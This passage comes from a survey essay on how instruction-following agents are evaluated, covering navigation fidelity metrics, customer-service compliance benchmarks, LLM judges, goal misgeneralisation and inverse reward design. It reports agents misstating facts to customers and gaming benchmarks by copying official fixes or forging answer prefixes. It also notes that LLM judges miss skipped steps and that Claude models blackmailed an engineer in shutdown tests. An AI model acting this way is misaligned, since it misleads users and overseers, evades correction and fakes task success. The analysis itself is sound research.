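They then trained two versions of the same agent, first with behavioural cloning and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, one version earned reward for getting closer to the goal and stopping near it. The other earned reward only at the end, for stopping near the goal plus its CLS. Ilharco and colleagues repeated the comparison a few months later with their own implementation and with nDTW in the reward. These are the results, in per cent, on Room-for-Room in buildings the agents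 had not seen.

| Experiment | Reward | Success | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | None (random walk) | 13.8 | 22.3 |
| Jain and colleagues | Arrival | 28.6 | 20.4 |
| Jain and colleagues | Arrival and CLS | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Arrival | 28.7 | 33.4 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Arrival and nDTW | 28.5 | 35.4 |

In the first experiment, the agent trained to reach the goal followed the described route no better than a random walk. Its CLS did not change when the researchers removed all but the last five words of the instruction, while the other agent's fell from 34.6 to 25.3. On the original Room-to-Room routes, the choice between the two rewards had made little difference.

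But the agent trained to arrive walked 32.5 metres on average, further than the described route and about three times the direct distance, so it was not taking shortcuts. It seems to have wandered through the building looking for a place to stop, and CLS penalises wandering as well as shortcuts. In the second experiment, an agent trained only to arrive had a CLS of 33.4, nearly as high as the best agent in the first experiment, and rewarding fidelity raised CLS by just 2 points and nDTW by 3.5. Rewarding the route therefore helped in both experiments, with little or no drop in arrivals, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on how the researchers had built and trained the agent.

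Room-for-Room is also rather artificial. In one example, the first half of the directions ends with an instruction to go out of the exit door and wait, and the second half begins with an instruction to turn around and enter the bedroom, a detour nobody had a reason for. The data set can test whether an agent sticks to a route, but it has no cases where leaving the route would do harm.

*Room-Across-Room* (2020) collected 126,000 new instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, and chose paths partly to counter known biases in the earlier data. But *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022), a survey with the same title as the original paper, still listed Room-to-Room as the most used benchmark.

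### Which measure do people agree with?

Ilharco and colleagues also showed nine people randomly generated maps, with one blue path and five orange ones in each question. The raters imagined they had told a robot to follow the blue path, and ranked the orange ones by how happy they would be to see the robot take them instead. The researchers then checked which measure's ranking was closer to each person's.

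Leaving out ties, nDTW was closer than CLS for 162 blue paths and further away for 46. Measures that depend only on the end point or the length did much worse. The distance between the agent's final position and the goal, for example, was closer than nDTW for 9 paths and further away for 254. In a second set of questions, nDTW multiplied by success did better than success alone in 219 comparisons and worse in 16. Compared with SPL, it did better in 219 and worse in 17.

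This is good evidence that nDTW matches people's sense of how similar two paths are. It can't show that people care which path a robot takes, because the raters had to assume they had already told it which one to take. They saw lines on a map, with no task for the robot to complete. If the robot had been fetching a glass of water, they might have preferred the shortest path.

### Correct records and incorrect conduct

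A language model agent that handles customer service has a procedure to follow, much as a navigation agent has a path through a building. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, the agent talks to a simulated customer, uses tools to look things up and make changes, and has a written policy on matters such as refunds. An attempt usually counts as a success if the company's database ends up in the right state.

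In *Beyond Task Completion* (March 2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas looked at how three models had achieved their successes. They had GPT-5 read each transcript and judge whether the agent had obeyed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. They called a success that failed on any of these a "corrupt success".

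| Model | Retail: reported success | Retail: success without violations | Airline: reported success | Airline: success without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of business. Counting the violations also changed the ranking, and Mistral Large 3 no longer ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking at retail. When Cao and colleagues required a model to complete the same task properly in all four attempts, the best result was GPT-5's 24% in retail.

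Some of these violations involve the agent giving people false information more than the method it used. In one case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up the account and found that the customer was an ordinary member, but then transferred them to a human colleague with a note calling them a Gold member. The benchmark recorded a success because the database was unchanged, as it should have been. In another case, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

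A customer who arrives at the airport six hours early did not get the result they wanted. The agent failed at the task itself, but the success detector did not register the failure because it checked only the booking. Such cases are common, with false statements about policy or data making up about 35% of GPT-5's violations in the airline cases, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. A more thorough check of the outcome would catch many of them without settling whether the method matters.

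### Rules of very different weight

Other violations are purely procedural and range from serious to trivial. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. They tested three older models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of the 58 runs where it got a perfect score.

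The violations were less alarming than they sound. One rule barred the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and breaches of it made up 449 of the 723 violations across all of Claude's runs, successful or not. In one perfect-scoring run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked for help with clashing bookings, and the agent correctly cancelled two of them. The checker flagged the agent for writing while calling tools, for remarking that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. The second lookup was a step in a plan that the checking system had generated for the task.

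Claude did a sum itself 11 times, although its instructions required it to use a calculator tool. In one case, it correctly added 248 and 259 to get 507. o4-mini committed a more serious violation seven times by changing an account without verifying who the customer was. Neither of the other models did this. Counting runs with at least one violation gives this failure the same weight as the remark about the itinerary.

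*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) avoided some of this by starting from the law. Its 120 customer-service tasks cover six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. In one, a customer tells the bank about an error on their account. Under a US rule called Regulation E, a bank that wants the customer to confirm this in writing has to say so during the same conversation and provide an address. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one of them had told the customer to send a letter.

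Seven models attempted every task, for a total of 840 runs. The final record was correct in 582 runs, but in 466 of those (80%) the agent had failed a check on the process. Only 14% of all runs passed on both the record and the process. The gap was especially wide in banking, where agents got the record right 94% of the time but passed on both only 6% of the time. GPT-5.4 did better than the much older GPT-4o-mini, but 68% of its correct results still involved a violation, compared with 96% for GPT-4o-mini.

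Not every rule in the benchmark is a legal duty, however. The insurance tasks require the agent to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller is entitled to report a claim. Yu and colleagues took this order from a company's workflow rather than from the regulations. Agents broke it in 47 of the 466 runs. As in the τ-bench study, a single violation of any severity failed a run.

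The results can depend heavily on the choice of rules. Normally, a program submits the customer's request once the customer has confirmed it. In a variant where GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Almost all of this drop was due to the scoring, which still contained a rule against agents submitting requests. Without the rules about submission, 18.3% of runs passed both checks.

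### How reliable are the judges?

All three studies used a language model as a judge to find at least some of the violations, so the judge's mistakes affect the figures. False alarms seem to be a fairly small problem. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 of the corrupt successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on 124. In some of the other seven, the judge had treated two ways of saying the same thing, such as "forfeited" and "non-refundable", as a contradiction. Yu and colleagues had an expert review 120 runs, and the expert confirmed 83 of the 87 failures the judge had flagged.

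The simulated customers also caused some errors. One customer agreed to a new booking, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could make it. The judge recorded this as a promise the agent had not kept. The airline's policy allowed the booking, but the benchmark would have marked the run as a failure if the agent had made it, because the run's correct outcome was an unchanged database.

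Violations the judge missed are harder to count. The review of the 131 corrupt successes can't reveal any, because it covered only runs the judge had flagged. In the expert's review, the judge had passed 10 of the 93 runs that the expert failed. The researchers had also used these runs to improve the judge, so it may do worse on others.

*ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges more directly by planting the violations. The researchers took 200 correct runs of written procedures and made six faulty versions of each, for example by leaving out a required step or swapping two steps. The best judge, GPT-5.4, never flagged a correct run but missed 29% of the 1,200 faulty ones. It did no better when given a chart of exactly which steps the case required. Even with the chart, it passed 157 of the 200 runs with a missing step and 185 of the 200 with steps in the wrong order,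 which together made up nearly all of its misses.

So this judge was good at noticing errors that appeared in a transcript but very bad at noticing when something was missing or out of order. If the judges in the other studies have the same weakness, those studies have undercounted skipped steps, though planted faults may be harder or easier to spot than real ones. The reported figures for the rules they tested are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. A judge can't settle the separate question of whether all those rules should be counted.

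GPT-5.4 did much better when Singh and colleagues gave it the narrower job of listing what the agent had done. A program then compared this list with a human-checked chart of required steps. The share of all runs classified correctly, including those without faults, rose from 75% to 98%. The verifier for the phone assistant in Gaia2 had improved in much the same way.

Researchers could reward a navigation agent for fidelity during training because a program can compute the distance between two paths exactly. But a judge that passes nearly four in five runs with a missing step would teach an agent that it can usually skip steps and still be rewarded. None of these four studies of language model agents tried to train one to follow procedures better.

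### When the method is part of the task

For many instructions, people just want the job done. Room-to-Room's directions, for example, existed only to help a robot find a place. Someone who describes the way to the kitchen will rarely mind if the robot takes a better route, but CLS and nDTW would both give it a lower score for doing so. Jain and colleagues wanted a measure that gives a perfect score only when the agent's route exactly matches the described one. That makes sense for testing whether an agent understands directions, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent serves the user.

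An agent can follow a procedure without repeating an exact sequence of actions. Singh and colleagues treat a procedure as a set of required steps, ordered only where one step depends on another. For example, an agent may have to check eligibility before approving a refund, but it can word the check as it likes and do other things in between. Similarly, the BabyAI verifier enforced an order for tasks joined by "after" but not for those joined by "and".

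To decide whether a step is required, it helps to imagine two runs that leave identical records, only one of which included the step. If the person who gave the instruction would have good reason to object to learning it was skipped, the step is part of the task. The bank's customer would object to not hearing about the letter, and the owner of a rescue robot would object to its crossing the unstable floor, even if the floor held.

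We should ask this about the rule in general, not only about the run in which the agent broke it. If a caller really is the account holder, skipping the identity check changes nothing. But the check exists for callers who are lying, and the agent can't tell who is lying until it has checked. The calculator is a milder case. Claude's sum was correct, but in the airline tasks Mistral Large 3 quoted a total of $282 when its own data implied $542. By contrast, probably no one would object to a message that accompanied a tool call, unless other software depended on the two being separate.

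The reply also assumes that the person who wants the result set the method. In customer service these are usually different people. The customer wants a refund or a new flight, while the rules come from the company or the law, often to protect the company, other customers or the same customer on another day. The passenger who claimed to be a Gold member would have been pleased with the agent's note, but a customer's satisfaction doesn't excuse an agent from a rule that someone else had a right to make. The result is what counts when a user has sole charge of a task and has described a method only as a suggestion.

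An agent often can't tell a firm rule from a suggestion, because both appear in the same block of text. "Use the calculator" and "verify the customer's identity" are both phrased as commands. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers mark which instructions are mandatory and which are guidance. That would make procedural failures easier to count fairly, and the agent would no longer have to guess.

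## Testing whether the agent uses and understands the words

Marking which instructions are mandatory helps only if the agent acts on the words. An agent may reach the goal, and even take the described route, because the building's layout or its own habits happen to match the instruction. Fidelity measures such as CLS can't detect this because they compare paths, not the reasons for choosing them. Early researchers tested for this mainly by removing the words or by combining familiar words in new ways.

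### Taking away an input

In an input ablation, researchers remove one of the agent's inputs, such as the instruction or the image, and measure how well the agent does without it. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk did this in *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) with Room-to-Room, the benchmark of directions through photographed houses. At each step, the agent normally receives the view, the directions, its previous action, and a list of possible moves, which shows when a wall is in the way. The researchers replaced the view, the directions or both with zeros, and trained a separate agent for each case.

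They also compared two training methods. In teacher forcing, the agent always makes the correct move during training, whatever it predicts, so it sees only the correct route. In student forcing, it makes the move it predicts and learns which move would have led back towards the goal. The table gives success rates in unfamiliar houses.

| What the agent received | Teacher forcing | Student forcing |
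|---|---|---|
| View and directions | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Directions only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| View only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| No training: a random direction and up to five steps forward | 16.3% | 16.3% |

With teacher forcing, the agent without vision did best. Even the agent with neither input slightly outperformed the untrained one, because it had learned habits from the routes, such as not turning left immediately after turning right. With student forcing, however, the agent with both inputs did much better than the others.

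An ablation therefore tests a data set and a training method together. The 22.1% shows only that teacher forcing had not taught the agent to use vision in new houses, not that vision is useless in Room-to-Room. Thomason and colleagues suggest that student forcing helped because the agent explored more and so had more practice matching words to views. But an agent without vision still had the best score in the table, so a score of 21.8% would not, by itself, be evidence that an agent was using vision.

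The agents without directions are more relevant to instruction-following. In unfamiliar houses, directions raised the success rate by 3 percentage points with teacher forcing and 8.5 with student forcing. In familiar houses, a student-forced agent succeeded 38.6% of the time with directions and 30.6% without them, or about four fifths as often.

The researchers found a similar shortcut in embodied question answering, where an agent has to find an object in a simulated house and answer a question about it. The full model answered 64.0% of the questions correctly, a model that received the questions but no images answered 48.8%, and always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%. Half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?", for example, were grey. On another set of questions, with randomly arranged rooms, a model without images did no better than guessing, while the full model scored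 88.3%. Like the balanced rewards in the room with the pencil, the random arrangement removed the benefit of ignoring an input.

Training that doesn't require the words may even make them harder to learn later. In the BabyAI grid world, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues taught agents to find a named object in a maze of nine rooms. Agents trained from scratch needed 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations. Agents that first practised in a single room with several objects needed only 183,000 to 216,000. Agents that first practised in a maze with just one object, where the instruction makes no difference, needed 444,000 to 602,000, which the researchers found counter-intuitive. These agents may have learned to ignore the instruction and then had to unlearn it, though nobody tested this.

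Input ablation can't show whether an agent understands a word it uses. For example, the question-answering model that was given no images used the word "bathtub" only to guess the answer "grey".

### New combinations of familiar words

A better test of understanding is whether an agent can follow a new instruction made from words it knows. The agent in the simulated room could do this with "red ladder", and AGILE did as well on held-out instructions as on familiar ones. BabyAI's hardest level used a much richer language. One instruction was to pick up a grey box behind the agent, then go to a grey key and open a door. After a million demonstrations, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' agent succeeded 77% of the time. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% with three small changes to the network and its visual input.

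An agent can't memorise every instruction in such a rich language, so it needs some ability to generalise to reach these scores. But the same program generated the training and test instructions, and nobody held back particular combinations of words for testing. The scores therefore don't show which words the agent understood.

In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) designed a test called gSCAN to find out whether an agent uses and understands the words in its commands. The agent, on a six-by-six grid, learns from over 300,000 demonstrations of commands such as "walk to the small red circle". Each test then uses one kind of combination that the researchers left out of the demonstrations.

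One of these tests checks whether the agent understands the word "small". Circles come in four sizes, numbered 1 to 4. In training, a circle of size 2 is often the target, but commands describe it as "the circle", "the green circle" or "the big circle", never "the small circle". In the test, the size 2 circle is near a larger one, and the command describes it as small. An agent that understands "small" will compare the circles on the grid and pick the smaller one, but an agent that has only associated the word with certain sizes has no reason to pick size 2.

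The agent carried out 35% of these commands correctly, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. Its score rose to 53% when the command also mentioned a colour. Whenever a command gave a size, a colour and a shape, the program placed two objects of that colour and shape on the grid, so guessing between them would score about 50%. The agent had apparently understood "red" and "circle", narrowed the choice to two objects, and picked one at random.

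A year later, *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested a general-purpose Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. This version passes information in both directions between the words and the picture of the grid. The table shows how often each agent produced exactly the right sequence of actions.

| What was new in the test | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
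|---|---|---|
| Only the arrangement of the grid | 98% | 100% |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55% | 100% |
| A red square as the target | 24% | 99% |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35% | 99% |
| Pushing a heavy square, after only pulling it | 93% | 100% |
| A target to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", after a single example | 0% | 0% |
| "While spinning" together with "pull" | 23% | 22% |

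Trained on gSCAN's own examples, the new network nearly solved most of the tests, including the one with "small". When Qiu and colleagues removed the two-way connection, its score on "small" fell to 43%. Better network design therefore accounted for much of this progress. But the network needed a lot of data, and on most tests its performance fell sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the examples.

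Most of the remaining failures involved how the agent moved rather than whether it found the target. In gSCAN, to walk "cautiously" means to look both ways before each step. Qiu and colleagues' agent reached the right place for 98% of these commands but never performed the whole sequence correctly. A success detector that checked only the final position would have given it a nearly perfect score on a word it had not learned. With "while spinning", it reached the right place 88% of the time. These are small versions of the problem with route directions and customer-service procedures, where a correct result can hide a failure to follow the instruction.

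### From template commands to human wording

People don't restrict themselves to the words in a simulator's templates. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), Hill, Mokrá and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether an agent trained on templates could follow commands typed by people. They used a simulated room with a bed, a tray and three movable objects. Training commands had the form "Put a mug on the tray". In the tests, people wrote whatever they liked, such as "place mug in the basket" or "Keep the cup in atub".

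The agent processed commands with BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The researchers kept BERT fixed while the rest of the agent learned by reinforcement learning, so that BERT would not specialise in the template language. For some agents, they also added typing errors to the training commands, replacing each letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard 1% of the time.

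| Agent | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Human commands |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 17% | 17% |
| No pretraining | 10% | 42% |
| No pretraining, with typing errors | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 47% | 43% |
| BERT, with typing errors | 70% | 70% |

All the trained agents followed at least 97% of the template commands. Pretraining helped most with synonyms, because BERT represents "cup" and "mug" in similar ways. This was early support for Luketina and colleagues' hope that knowledge from ordinary text would help agents cope with paraphrases. On human commands, pretraining alone made almost no difference. Pretraining combined with typing errors did best, so robustness to misspelling was a large part of the problem.

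Five people who had not written the commands scored 69% on the same kind of test, about the same as the best agent. Some commands were unclear or wrong, such as one that called a toy train a tractor. Hill and colleagues concluded that their agent's score was close to the best possible, at least for putting one of ten kinds of object on a bed or a tray.

BERT gave the agent information about which words were alike, but did not affect which outcome earned the reward. The researchers still had to write a program that checked whether the right object was on the right surface, and the agent still had to learn its goal from that reward.

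### Learning a goal that only looks right

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a success detector that makes no mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

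They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct throughout. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned.

When training doesn't show an agent which feature of its goal matters, the agent's own tendencies determine which one it follows. In another experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to look for the colour and not the shape. Neither choice was obviously mistaken, because the training rewards were consistent with both.

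More varied training helps if it separates the two goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, moving the cheese around a small area near the corner was not enough. The agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues. In each, the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?"

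The prompt had told Gopher to give the answer when it knew all the values, and the model could add 6 and 2. But it behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering, which fitted all ten examples. Even though Gopher had learned from a huge amount of text, it followed the pattern in the examples over the plain meaning of the instruction.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new situation. This is hard to check in early instruction-following agents because the words specify the goal. The gSCAN agent that walked competently to the wrong circle looks like the CoinRun agent, but it probably didn't know what "small" meant, so it lacked the ability to do the task. It is much less plausible that Gopher failed because it didn't understand.

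The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving the first model should make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will also become better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Changing the instruction at a fork

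Navigation agents now usually start from pretrained models that have already learned words like "left" and "stairs". *NAVBIND* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four such agents act on those words. The researchers found places where two routes in the same building run together and then separate. They brought the agent to the fork along one route and gave it directions that began by describing the way it had come. They changed only the rest of the directions, so one version might tell the agent to turn left and the other to continue up the stairs.

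This avoids two weaknesses of input ablation, because the agent keeps all its inputs and the researchers test the original agent instead of training another one. Each instruction also has a correct response, so the test can show whether the agent's behaviour changes in the right way.

For each fork, the researchers compared the agent's next four actions under the two instructions. They also measured how much an instruction raised the probability of the actions it called for:

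d = log p(actions for route A | instruction A) − log p(actions for route A | instruction B)

They averaged this over the actions and repeated it for route B. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 when the directions call for a left turn and 0.3 when they call for the stairs. Then d is log 2, or about 0.69. If the instruction makes no difference, d is 0.

| Model | Reported navigation success | Same actions under both instructions | Average d | Both routes more likely under their own instruction |
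|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 0.01 | 29.2% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 0.84 | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 0.36 | 72.9% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 0.44 | 70.6% |

Uni-NaVid had the highest navigation success but took the same action at 86% of forks regardless of the instruction. On average, the right instruction made an action only about 1% more likely for Uni-NaVid, but 2.3 times as likely for StreamVLN. In the last column, chance alone would give about 25%. The other three models still produced identical actions at a quarter to a third of the forks, and at least one of the two responses had to be wrong in each of those cases.

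The test has limits. The success rates come from whole routes in a standard benchmark, not from these forks, and four actions may be too few for a model that responds late or corrects itself. Directions joined from two sources can also be awkward to read. But these problems affected all four models, and only Uni-NaVid showed almost no response to the change.

StreamVLN took the same actions whichever way it was told to go at 27% of forks between left and right, and at 37% of forks between left and straight ahead. It also responded less to the remaining directions after completing a long part of the instruction. Language model agents normally get longer instructions, so a similar test on them would be useful.

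### Taking away an input the agent should not need

Software agents rarely have trouble understanding the task. An agent may understand that the user wants it to fix a bug, but find a copy of the official fix instead of writing its own. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks to find out in how many the agent had solved the task legitimately.

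The researchers call a pass "unearned" if the verifier gave full credit but the work did not show the intended ability. Some unearned passes result only from a weak verifier. In one, an agent claimed to have checked a list of artworks when the page had returned only an introduction. The researchers counted a violation only if they had evidence that the agent had deliberately used a trick that could affect the grade. In one violation, the agent knew the first six characters of the right answer and invented a constant that made its own result start with them.

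Language models judged the runs. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed with each other on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. This is encouraging, but it covers only the easier cases and doesn't show whether the models judged the eight disputed runs correctly.

On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks that involved a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most violations involved finding the official fix in the project's version history.

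The rate probably didn't fall just because the newer models passed fewer tasks. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, it was 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. However, the models did not all have the same access to the version history or the internet, and a model that can't reach the official fix can't copy it, whatever its goal. Luo and colleagues do not credit the improvement to better alignment.

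The repairs by Luo and colleagues are a more direct test. They removed something the agent should not have needed, whereas the input ablation by Thomason and colleagues removed something it should have needed and found that it sometimes managed without. In one coding task, Opus 4.7 had copied the fix from the version history. After the researchers removed the fix, the same model solved the task honestly, so it had been able to all along. In another task, three models had downloaded a published description of an industrial robot instead of working it out from the shapes of its parts. When each model tried three more times without internet access, only one of the nine attempts succeeded.

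The coding case meets Shah and colleagues' condition because the model was capable of the intended work, but it may not be goal misgeneralisation. If similar shortcuts earned rewards in training, the model learned to copy because the detector was faulty, and the remedy is to repair the detector. An audit of finished runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Training on cases like the test

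Developers also want models to learn general values, and they face the same difficulty as the designers of CoinRun. Anthropic found that language models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

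Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, even though in the test the model faces the dilemma itself. It reduced misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

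A model that behaves well on cases like the test may have learned to avoid harm, or it may only have learned to recognise that kind of story and respond as its trainers want. The training examples reward both equally. This would explain the results, though they don't prove it. Advice about other people's dilemmas is less tied to one kind of story, so a narrow rule about the test would help the model less.

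*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that examples alone don't determine which goal a model learns. Before the usual alignment training, the researchers trained models on artificial documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then learn different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. As with the yellow gem, the agent's existing tendencies determined what it learned from the examples. Here, however, the researchers could influence those tendencies with text, and doing so substantially reduced harmful behaviour in agents.

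### How much did pretraining solve?

Early agents spent most of their training learning what words mean, a problem that pretraining has largely solved. By 2020, a fixed text model could already help an agent with words absent from the agent's own training. Pretraining doesn't account for all the progress, since a better network also greatly improved the gSCAN results. The problem also isn't completely solved, because some robot reward models change their output when the instruction is paraphrased.

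An agent may know what a word means and still not act on it. The four navigation models had similar success rates but varied widely in how much they responded to a changed instruction. Measuring this requires situations where following the instruction and following the other cues lead to different actions, such as a fork in the path or a coin in an unusual place. An ordinary benchmark may contain very few such situations.

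Pretraining also makes the question of goals more pressing in one respect, because an agent that understands the whole task can also understand the benchmark around it, including where someone might have left the answer. An agent that doesn't understand "small" can't pursue the intended goal, but it also can't use the word for much else. On the other hand, a pretrained model can read about its intended values, which gives developers a way to influence its goals that they didn't have with the CoinRun agent.

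Varied training is still the most direct remedy, but a designer has to know which wrong goals to rule out. This was easy with the coin because the researchers had created the confusion themselves. For a model trained on thousands of tasks, nobody can list all the goals that would have earned the same rewards, so the separate audits in *Teaching Claude Why* were more informative than another test of the same kind.

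## Incomplete instructions, the user's intent, and asking questions

An agent can understand every word of an instruction and still not know what to do. For example, Bahdanau and colleagues arbitrarily defined "above" as immediately above. Even with that definition, they pointed out, an instruction to put a red circle above a blue square doesn't specify where on the grid the two blocks should go. That gap is harmless because any place will do. The definition of "above" matters more, because it determines whether a circle two squares higher counts as a success. AGILE's agent had to infer the definition from examples of finished tasks.

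People rarely give a language model agent thousands of examples with their instructions. An instruction is underspecified if it leaves open something the agent must decide before it can act. Early researchers had three main ideas about what the agent should do in that case. It could infer what the person wanted, decide whether to obey at all, or ask for clarification.

### Treating the reward as evidence

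*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with an example of a designer's omission. Alice, an engineer, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward for this and tests it on terrain with only dirt and grass. The reward has no sensible penalty for lava, so if the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through.

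They proposed that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants instead of as the definition of it. Their method assumes that she chose a reward that works well, by her own standards, in the world where she tried it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

Here V is the true reward the robot would collect on average in that training world if it followed the written reward, and β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

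In an example with invented numbers, the robot can reach the target in the training world by crossing six squares of dirt or four squares of grass. Alice's written reward subtracts 1 point for each dirt square and 3 for each grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. The table compares four guesses about what she really wants. It assumes that β is 1, that the penalty for each dirt square is always 1 point, and that the only other reward she could have written would have sent the robot over the grass.

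| Guess about what Alice wants | True value of dirt route | True value of grass route | Probability that she writes this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3, lava costs 10 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% |
| Grass costs 3, lava costs nothing | −6 | −12 | 99.8% |
| Grass costs 3, lava earns 10 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% |
| Grass costs 1 | −6 | −4 | 12% |

The last guess now looks unlikely, because someone who minded grass so little would probably have written a different reward. But the training world had no lava, so Alice's choice is no evidence about lava, and the first three guesses fit her choice equally well.

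In a new world, the robot can cross six squares of dirt or take a shortcut over two squares of dirt and two of lava. The written reward for the dirt route is −6 and for the shortcut −2, so a robot that follows it literally crosses the lava. Averaging the three guesses about lava's value doesn't help, because the shortcut is worth −22, −2 and 18 under them, which also averages −2. The robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the least favourable guess. The shortcut is then worth −22, and the robot stays on the dirt.

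In their simulated grid worlds, this approach kept the robot away from lava much more reliably than following the written reward. It also helped with a form of reward hacking. The researchers gave the robot two sensors that had always agreed in training, then added squares that one sensor read as the target and the other as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method worked less well when the written reward depended on a program that first sorted the terrain into familiar types. The robot then had to find a simple reward that would explain the resulting behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about that reward.

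The third guess in the table shows the drawback of this caution. If the unfamiliar squares had contained gold, the robot would have avoided them too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this problem and expected the robot would need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### What the speaker could have said instead

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their method with pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. In this comparison, a designer choosing a reward is like a speaker choosing a sentence. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

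*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) applied this reasoning to instructions. One of its examples is "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". An ordinary agent passed two objects as instructed, but walked too far and ended up at a sofa. A better agent would infer that anyone describing that longer route would probably have said "go to the sofa".

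Their agent uses a listener network, which predicts routes from descriptions, and a speaker network, which predicts descriptions from routes. The listener proposes some routes, and the agent picks the one that the speaker would be most likely to describe with the words the agent received. Suppose the speaker would mention two objects 30% of the time for the shorter route but only 5% of the time for the route to the sofa. The words are then six times as likely if the person meant the shorter route.

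This improved instruction-following accuracy by up to 10% in most of the four settings Fried and colleagues tried. The reverse procedure, in which a speaker picks the description a listener is most likely to follow correctly, helped more. People followed the resulting instructions correctly 12 to 46 percentage points more often.

Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, took the idea to the photographed houses of Room-to-Room. For a description d, their agent generates up to 40 candidate routes r and chooses the one with the highest

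P_speaker(d | r)^λ × P_follower(r | d)^(1−λ)

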